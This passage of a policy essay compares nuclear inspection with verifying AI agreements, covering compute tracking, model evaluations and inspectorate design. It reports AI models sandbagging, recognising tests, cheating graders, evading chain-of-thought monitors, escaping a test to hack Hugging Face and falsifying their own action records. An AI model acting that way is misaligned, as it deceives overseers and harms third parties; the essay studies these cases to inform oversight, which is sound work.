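Inspectors can check a training run in a similar way by repeating parts of it. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals, along with the data used between them. An inspector picks an interval at random, runs the same program on the same data from the saved weights, and checks whether it produces the next set. The inspector doesn't have to know why the program works. Rounding differences between machines can slightly change the result of an honest repeat, so inspectors have to tolerate some mismatch, which a cheating developer might exploit. People who can read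 the code also have to check that the data are genuine and that the agreement allows the program.

### People and pictures

Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A training run with 32,000 chips needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, while one with 150 chips might need only a few trusted people. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful for the same large runs that inspectors have the best chance of detecting by other means.

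AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could work on site beside a company's staff, question them about their work and examine the hardware by hand. They could also have the company's own AI systems, or outside ones they trust, search its records for possible violations, which could greatly help a small team. But using a company's AI to investigate the company is a bit like letting the plant's staff run the laboratory, which went badly in the 1967 warhead test.

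*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods and groups them by how much access they require, starting with those that a government can use from outside a country's borders without its permission. The draft superintelligence treaty assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are, but pictures of a building cannot show which model is being trained inside.

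Trials of some of this equipment have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes pilot projects and gives examples of claims a developer might want to prove, such as that certain chips run existing models and never train new ones. Amodo has a commercial interest because it builds this kind of measuring equipment. It also supplied the H200 used in both studies of supply current.

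### Where chips differ from uranium

Chips have far more lawful uses than highly enriched uranium, so finding a large number of them proves little. Cankaya and colleagues make this point about compute in general. One response is to watch only large groups of chips. Another is to change how operators connect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, linking 128 chips by fast connections but giving the group only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from users but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange in an efficient training run. An unauthorised fast cable would then be a violation in itself, like the unlicensed mine in the 1946 plan, and an inspector could see the cable without knowing what data it carries.

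Anyone who copies a trained model's weights gets the model without having to train it. The copying leaves no gap in the accounts, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Scher and Thiergart want strong security to keep weights inside data centres that inspectors already monitor closely. This could work for models whose developers keep the weights secret, but it is too late once somebody has published them. Inspectors would have as little hope of recovering published weights as the IAEA had of recovering every copy of the Khan network's drawings.

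Developers can also spread training over several sites. At 5,000 chips per site, the 10²⁶ run would need seven sites, none of them especially large. Tracking chips rather than buildings helps, because the total is the same wherever the chips are. The sites must also exchange data, which inspectors could detect with network taps if they knew about the sites. But Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, which would cost more and affect more lawful users.

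A threshold on one large training run also misses a growing part of the work. After this run, called pre-training, developers train the model further on particular tasks, and they can let it do more computation before it answers. Someone could therefore start with an existing model and add abilities with far less compute than its makers used. An inspectorate could respond by adding up all the compute that went into a model and its predecessors. Counting the computation used to produce answers is harder, because ordinary customers' use of AI involves the same kind of computation. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to look beyond pre-training.

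Finally, a computer log is much easier to alter than the americium in a sample of plutonium. Chips report their own power use and temperature, but the operator's software reads these figures, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could invent them or replay them from an earlier, permitted job. That is why sensors and taps would go outside the chips. A hash handed over on the day makes the data more like isotopic evidence, because inspectors can detect any later change. It cannot show that the data were accurate to begin with, so inspectors still have to repeat the work or compare it with the power readings.

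### What inspectors would have to know, and for how long

An inspectorate that counts chips and watches data centres would mostly need to measure well and know where to look. Its staff could learn to check serial numbers, protect sensors, choose random samples and follow the chip trade without having trained a model. They would be more likely to fail at knowing where to look, as the IAEA was, because they can't put sensors at a site they haven't found.

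The inspectorate would need some ability to recognise what it sees, but only a fairly small group of experts would need to have it. They would read declared programs, update the detection software, and decide how far to lower the threshold each year. To set the threshold, they would need to stay in close contact with the frontier so that they learn about new training methods soon after developers invent them. None of these tasks requires the inspectorate to build a frontier model, though some of the experts would probably need to have worked on one elsewhere.

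For any particular capability, this arrangement works only for a limited time. A run that needs 32,000 chips today would need 1,000, the lower edge of what Baker and colleagues set out to cover, in a little over three years at the threefold rate and just under two at the sixfold rate. Faster chips would shorten both periods, while limits on chip sales or research might lengthen them. After that, counting chips would no longer reliably keep others from reaching that capability, though it could still reveal attempts to build something far larger. The inspectorate would then depend more on testing what models can do, and a model, unlike uranium, may affect the result of its test.

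## What can evaluators learn about a model more capable than they are?

An AI model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, do worse than it could, or look for the answer key, whereas a sample of uranium cannot react to being inspected. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory point out that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. They know of nothing comparable that would reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens. They also doubt that studying the numbers inside a model can yet produce evidence that AI experts in general would accept.

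How much a model's greater capability hinders an inspector depends on who is hiding something. People may hide a programme on their own, as Iraq did before 1991. The inspector then needs access to sites, records and samples, and the hidden model's abilities matter little. People may also have help from an AI system better than the inspector's, which could write thousands of consistent false records or search the inspector's software for weaknesses. Nuclear inspectors have never faced this, because centrifuges cannot help forge records. Finally, a model may mislead its testers without anyone asking it to. It then misleads its developer too, which gives the developer a reason to help the inspector.

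### When the test is too short

One of the best-known measures of what AI models can do comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests them. It estimates a model's "50% time horizon". As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is not how long the model can keep running. It is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve of the form

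chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The method needs tasks that the model often fails. In January 2026 METR's suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person more than eight hours. If *k* is 0.6, a model that succeeds on 60% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 31 hours, and one that succeeds on 75% has a horizon of about 100 hours. With about 30 long tasks, the two models' results would differ by only four or five tasks. METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

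In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's capabilities depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
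|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The middle range extends to more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which left little data to constrain the curve. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

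METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement partly on the general trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, much as American seismologists needed Soviet figures to calculate an explosion's yield from its tremor. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

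METR mainly lacked long tasks, so cleverer testers alone would not have solved the problem. Somebody has to write the tasks, and people have to do them to find out how long they take. Timing three people on each of thirty month-long tasks would take seven and a half years of skilled work. Recognising the cheating took a different skill, because METR had to understand what the model had done well enough to say that it broke the rules.

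An accurate score may also measure the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from verification, because inspectors could confirm that a model scores below an agreed limit on a weapons test without knowing whether such a model is safe.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked AI models to tell the two apart. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. People did better, at 92%.

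Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and testers can search it for remarks about being tested. In one OpenAI training run that the company studied with Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The rate can also fall from one model to the next. Apollo found that a version of GPT-5.5 mentioned in 43% of samples that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Forkast, a trade news site, reported a figure of 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

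The lower figure might mean that the newer model thinks less about tests, or only that it writes less about them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 runs and its monitors notice 80, but they notice only 8 for its successor. The successor may have misbehaved in 10 runs, with monitors as good as before, or in 100 runs, with monitors that now catch only 8% of cases. METR made this point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose bad behaviour was fairly open. METR found that openness somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, but said it could become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour.

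Recognising a test also changes a model's behaviour. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding a broken rule from its user. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the model acted covertly less often when its reasoning mentioned a test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

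One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had GPT-5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, where they could have sabotaged safety research. The simulation copied the tools and surroundings of a real deployment closely enough that the models could not reliably tell the two apart. The study found no confirmed sabotage.

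The subject of the test was harder to disguise. AISI found that models, when prompted to judge, could still reliably tell alignment tests from harmless real work. This may be hard to fix, because good opportunities to sabotage safety research are rare in normal use, so a scenario built around one will look unusual however well the testers copy the office software. A test can surprise a model, as a random check surprises a plant operator, only if the model can't tell it from real work.

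### Models that hide an ability

A model may also perform below its ability on tests for dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could arrange this to keep the model below a legal limit. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that ordinary instructions could make models from OpenAI and Anthropic do poorly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on general ones. They also trained a model to hide an ability until a user typed a password.

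AISI later turned this into a contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Jordan Taylor and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Questioning the models was not enough, because some imitated a weaker model convincingly. Training worked much better. After training on a single correct example of the task, the underperforming models showed their full ability. Inspectors who want to know how dangerous a model could be need this higher score, but it doesn't prove that the model had been holding back, because honest models can improve with extra training too.

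In this contest, being allowed to train a copy of the model helped more than skill at questioning it. That is a lot to ask of a company, which would have to either trust outsiders with access to its most valuable property or let them work inside its building. It is also unclear whether one example would be enough against a model that resisted without having been trained to, since the contest's first team had deliberately trained the failures into the model.

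Newer models may need less help to hide an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's latest model, released in September, controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid encoded reasoning in ordinary text. Because OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, these tests mostly bear on cases where a developer or user asks a model to deceive an inspector.

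### What outside testers found in Astra

OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI’s Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes a trap that OpenAI also set. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking test and planted a second answer in the surrounding test software, where a model that broke the rules could find it. Misbehaviour on tests like this fell from a high rate to nearly zero.

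Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote in posts quoted by Transformer that this looked like "whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI had suppressed particular behaviours without changing whatever caused them. Zero failures in 1,000 runs would normally show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. But that holds only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. A few days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to add that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

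AISI built its own simulation, based on the summer's incidents, to see whether Astra would hack or trick people to complete a difficult task. In September it reported that Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software the real target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters for blocking hacking, and all the targets were simulated, so these rates are not estimates of what customers will see.

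The testers could not have matched Astra at hacking, but they had a complete record of its actions and a list of permitted targets, so they could recognise an attack on anything else. They also knew what behaviour to look for, because earlier models had done something similar in the real world. It would be harder to build a test for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

Tests of this kind can cause the harm they are meant to detect. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, some aimed at real targets, in 122 of its own test runs with other models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was not surprised, since AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their filters.

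### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to work through long tasks) escaped from a hacking test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigation that followed is the closest AI has come to a special inspection. The company under inspection was not the first to notice the attack.

Hugging Face detected the break-in from a combination of warnings in its security system, which uses a language model to sort through them. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used its own AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked real attack data. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on its own computers.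 GLM-5.2 was probably weaker than the unreleased OpenAI model that carried out most of the attack. It could still work out what had happened, though not who was behind it, because the attackers had left traces in logs that Hugging Face kept.

OpenAI had seen several warnings. In its technical report, the company says that around 26 May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test. They understood that the agents were using a software store as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. The managers responsible for such incidents did not understand what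 the messages meant.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI had another alert on 19 July. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The two companies had been investigating the same event from opposite sides. As in North Korea, the decisive step was to compare two sets of evidence that should have been unrelated. That requires access to both sets but no great knowledge of hacking.

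OpenAI then let in outsiders, two METR staff and Greenblatt, who spent six days there for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

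The records showed that OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and that the agents looked for a way to fool the program that graded their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program operated. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and a few raised ethical objections, but this rarely stopped them.

Some agents had also interfered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, the recorded action differed from the one the agent had taken. The cases found were small, obvious experiments. The investigators could not rule out cleverer ones, though they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts first. The agents were trying to deceive the marking program, which they wrongly assumed would read their actions, and seemed unconcerned that anyone might read their reasoning. North Korea similarly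 handed over samples without knowing how much a laboratory could learn from them. Future models may better anticipate what evaluators can learn from their reasoning.

The investigators also checked whether the records were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set. They then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If 5% of the messages had come from missing agents, a sample of 100 would include at least one such message 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). From this check they judged that their set covered well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts lacked small parts.

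Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The same sum would pay for about eight IAEA field checks at their average cost. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but it overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. It often accepted the attacking agents' view of their own behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no deliberate lies, but says its method would not have been robust against them. The investigators thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have done the job in six days without AI.

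The evaluators could not question the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. This was sensible for safety, but it meant losing evidence, as the IAEA's team in Iraq did when it blew up buildings before learning what they were for. OpenAI also chose the dates the evaluators could study. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

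OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says no important removal went undisclosed. METR admits it was aware, while drafting, that it didn't want to discourage other companies from letting investigators in. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that American air crash investigators have. METR thinks a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

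### Does a guard have to match what it guards?

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, thinks a guard must be at least as smart as the AI agent it watches. He said so in June 2025, when he launched an organisation to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. He and his colleagues propose this system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One of its uses would be to estimate the chance that another system's planned action will cause harm, and to block the action if the chance is too high. To judge whether a plan is safe, a guard has to foresee where the plan leads.

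His proposal would avoid some of the dangers of a frontier guardian, since a system without goals should have no reason to seek power or deceive its owners. The system would still be expensive and worth stealing, and nobody has yet shown that one this capable would remain without goals.

The best attempt to measure the effect of a capability gap partly supports Bengio. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had AI models of different strengths play games in which one oversees or opposes another. They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess uses. If the overseer's score in a game is *G* and its opponent's is *S*, then

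chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *G*) / 400))

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" reports how each model's score in a game changed with its general ability. It then estimates how well a weak model could supervise a much stronger one through a chain in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. The results below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps.

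| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Win a party game about finding hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw that another model planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop another model from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap grows. However, the formula depends on scores in the particular game, so an overseer that is weaker in general can still win if the game favours it. Suppose the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Against a model 400 points stronger, the overseer has a 50% chance. With one model in between, each step has a gap of 200 points and a 76% chance of success, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three in between, each of the four steps has an 85% chance, but all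 four succeed only 52% of the time because there are more steps that can fail. If the overseer has no such advantage, even the first extra step lowers the chance of success.

Nuclear inspectors had large advantages of this kind. They chose which cans to measure, and the operator could not change how fast plutonium-241 decays. The four games give the overseer little like either advantage, so they may understate what a weaker guardian could do with good records and random checks. They may also overstate it, because the models played by the rules and could not attack the overseer.

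Weaker judges did better in other experiments. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue over questions about a story that the judge had not read. The debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. The debaters' main advantage over the judges was that they had read the story. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested judges that had the same information as the debaters but were less capable, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This result may be the better guide to a guardian below the frontier, which would often have the same documents as the model it watches but understand less of them.

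A weak overseer learns most about a stronger model when it can read that model's reasoning. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o, an older model, to look for cheating by a more capable one. It caught 95% of serious cases when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when they trained the stronger model to avoid thoughts that the monitor would flag, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a weak monitor also catches more when given more computing time, especially if it can read the reasoning. An inspectorate with an older model could therefore make up some of the gap in capability by running it for longer.

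The advantage shrinks if the watched model knows about the monitor. Neil Kale and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* that this knowledge made monitors much less reliable, while telling the monitor more about the situation helped less than they had expected. Weak models could watch stronger ones fairly reliably when their work was better organised, for example by summarising a long record in parts before judging the whole. These experiments used models that wrote out much of what they were doing. Astra writes down less that would incriminate it, and OpenAI now wants ways to check models that don't depend on their chain of thought.

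## Who would inspect AI developers, and where would the expertise come from?

A weaker model can help watch a stronger one only if it is allowed to see what the stronger one is doing. The IAEA gets its access from treaties that nearly every country has signed. No worldwide body has similar rights to inspect AI developers, and most outsiders who examine advanced models see what the developers agree to show them.

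The table lists the main existing, promised and proposed arrangements. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models.

| Inspector | Standing | Access | Where the expertise comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worldwide "IAEA for AI" | Proposal | Whatever a treaty grants | Its own staff, probably with experts on loan |
| AISI, in Britain | At work | What developers allow | Government staff, some of them from AI companies |
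| METR, in the United States | At work | What developers allow | Its own researchers, with donors' money |
| The EU's AI Office | At work, with power to fine since August 2026 | Documents, models and source code, by law | Officials and independent experts |
| Evaluators inside a company | Anthropic and OpenAI promised them in September 2026 | About what an employee sees | Outside evaluation groups |
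| Auditors under the White House accord | Six companies signed in September 2026 | No legal right to any | Outside auditors |

### An "IAEA for AI"

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted an AI regulator modeled on nuclear regulation (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues suggested that an international authority should inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits and restrict what developers release. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear field.

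Panda and McKeon (2026) write in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI thinkers tend to move freely between two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that nuclear work inside a state is civilian, while arms control treaties let states check on each other. An agreement on AI between the United States and China would mainly be the second kind. Both countries have people who can build frontier models, so neither would have to train experts from scratch, though most of those people work for companies. A country without a frontier developer would have to rely on an international staff, as most members of the IAEA do.

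Treaties with many members usually need such a staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that these treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, against 4.9% for two-party treaties. They propose creating a new organisation rather than giving the work to the IAEA. Their model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors and is used to dealing with private industry. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use, and inspectors would visit when something looked odd.

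Under their plan, an unusual reading would start an inspection automatically. Treaties that rely on one government to accuse another tend to fail when the suspect has a powerful ally, and the IAEA's caution over Syria fits that pattern. But false alarms could overwhelm the inspectors. If the network monitored 1,000 data centres and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, inspectors would face about ten false alarms a day. The IAEA carried out about eight field checks a day in total in 2025. Inspectors could make the alarm less sensitive, but governments would then argue about where to set it, and some would be trying to influence whether a particular data centre was inspected.

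### How deep inspections go

Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 in *Trust but Quantify*. They used six features, including how much access inspectors get and whether inspections start automatically. The American treaties with Moscow scored highest, with 58.69 for START I, 56.84 for New START and 53.74 for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention, whose members never agreed on a verification system, scored 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored only about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones.

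Wan and colleagues think politics explains the scores better than danger does. In their view, Washington and Moscow could demand thorough checks because each had the same incentive and ability to do so. That doesn't explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which ranked fourth with a score of 48.82 although only Iran had to admit inspectors. Iran accepted them in return for sanctions relief. An AI developer, or a country that wants more chips, might accept a similar bargain.

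The scores also depend on weights the team chose, and they measure what an agreement provides for, so New START kept its high score through years without inspections. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to settle for reports and checks triggered by particular events. They think deep access to systems and training data will be much harder to get.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) asks which of the agency's methods would transfer to AI, leaving aside whether AI needs an IAEA. She reviews 24 tools the agency uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and discusses three in detail.

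She rates a database of public information as the most feasible option. The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and an AI program ranks them by relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. An independent research group could build a similar system for AI without permission.

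Krawec gives a middling rating to voluntary reports, in which developers would publish more than they do now about incidents, outside audits and attempts to break their models' safeguards. She gives a low rating to a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre, because no existing authority could demand it.

This order is a problem for catching cheats. The database needs nobody's consent, but it contains only what somebody has published. It might have helped with Iraq in the 1980s, when newspapers were discussing the centrifuge work, but it would have included nothing about the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face announced it. The inventory would reveal more, and checking it takes little knowledge of AI, so inspectors mainly lack the legal authority to do it.

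### Pay, and knowledge that goes out of date

An inspectorate that tests models needs at least some people with frontier experience, who are expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. A senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with few private-sector jobs, whereas AI developers would try to hire away the best AI inspectors.

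Governments could afford the total bill. Fifty engineers would cost $25 million a year at the lower figure and $150 million at the higher one, which is about what the IAEA spent on all its verification in 2022. It would be harder to run an international civil service in which some people earn twenty times as much as their colleagues. Pay is not the only thing that draws people, though. AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and evaluators sometimes get to study models that nobody else outside the developer has seen. The consultants of 1946 also expected interesting work to attract good staff.

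Keeping the staff up to date is a separate problem. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses experienced people as a result. If AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, an inspector who left a developer at the start of a seven-year term would be between three and fourteen rounds of change behind by the end. If engineers had to wait two years before inspecting a former employer, to avoid a conflict of interest, they would start one to four rounds behind.

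Expertise in nuclear weapons goes out of date more slowly than expertise in AI. Kelley's training at the American weapon laboratories was still useful in Libya in 2004, and the IAEA could go years without needing anyone like him. AI inspectors would have to keep learning from the people they inspect, or from others doing the same work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies while models are still in training. The Indian Express describes the idea in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, an interview with Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology. Evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, including to the systems that train the model, and checkpoints would apply when a model showed particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed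 to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

The closest thing to an inspection of an AI developer so far is the six days that METR's investigators spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They depended on the dates and records that OpenAI gave them, while an evaluator who was there all year could notice what was missing. She might have seen June's alert about the hacking test and disagreed with the decision to let the run continue. But she might also have agreed with it, because the people who made it had enough expertise.

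Zhao stresses that this is a proposal, not American regulation. A company can ask evaluators it has invited to leave, but a state under treaty safeguards cannot legally suspend those safeguards, although Iran has done so in practice.

Evaluators who share an office with the staff may also come to see things as the staff do. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them to another site after at most seven years to limit this problem. The plants' owners pay for most of the regulator's work through fees but have no say in who inspects them. Any similar system for AI would also have to settle who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it uses their free computing credits.

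China has no equivalent of the embedded evaluator. According to Zhao, its regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, and a national framework lists as risks models that deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. The framework is only guidance, and the binding rules apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China, so a model that never leaves the company could avoid much of the scrutiny. OpenAI had not released the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

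Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, addresses that gap in a proposal for the United States. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government on how much of their research AI systems are doing, and would have four business days to report any important change. ARI argues that otherwise only the laboratories can tell whether safety standards are keeping up with the frontier. But the laboratories would be reporting on themselves, and the scientific advisers to the UN wrote in 2025 that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. A federal office would also need people able to tell when a report was misleading.

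### Auditors and regulators

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. The closest equivalent in the United States is a voluntary accord with no legal force, which President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

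Listed companies also hire their own auditors, and Enron is an example of what can go wrong. The energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, just over half of it for services other than the audit, and collapsed the following year. Congress then set up a public board to oversee auditors and stopped them selling most other services to the companies they audit. Financial auditors apply agreed accounting rules, but AI auditors have no accepted standard for what makes a model safe, so an AI company could more easily shop around for a friendly opinion.

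The European Union has gone furthest in creating legal powers to inspect AI developers. Under its AI Act, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

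The experts on the Act's scientific panel must be independent of every developer. This rule is sensible, but it excludes most of the people who know the newest models best, including former employees who still depend on a developer's goodwill or shares. Like the Chinese rules, the Act mostly concerns models that a company puts on the market, and it generally doesn't cover research and testing before that point.

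### Borrowing from a rival

The IAEA borrowed its weapon designers from a few governments, but an AI inspectorate would have to borrow experts from a few competing companies, most of them American and the rest mainly Chinese.

An engineer on loan from a rival would probably understand the inspected company's work. But she would also learn secrets that are very valuable to her employer, and her employer might gain if she found a violation. No treaty protects AI secrets as the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects bomb designs, so the inspected company would have to protect its own, probably by refusing to let her in.

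The inspected company can supply the expertise instead, as OpenAI did when METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the evidence. The IAEA never had to rely on unchecked assessments of Iraq's bomb programme from Iraq's own bomb designers.

An inspectorate could reduce these risks by pairing engineers from two rival companies and publishing only what both accept. Or it could ask the engineers to list what to look for, as the two engineers in Libya did for equipment, and send other people to look. It could also use a rival's model without involving the rival's staff. Hugging Face did this in July, running a Chinese company's open-weight model on its own computers, so the Chinese company saw none of the data.

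### Washington and Beijing

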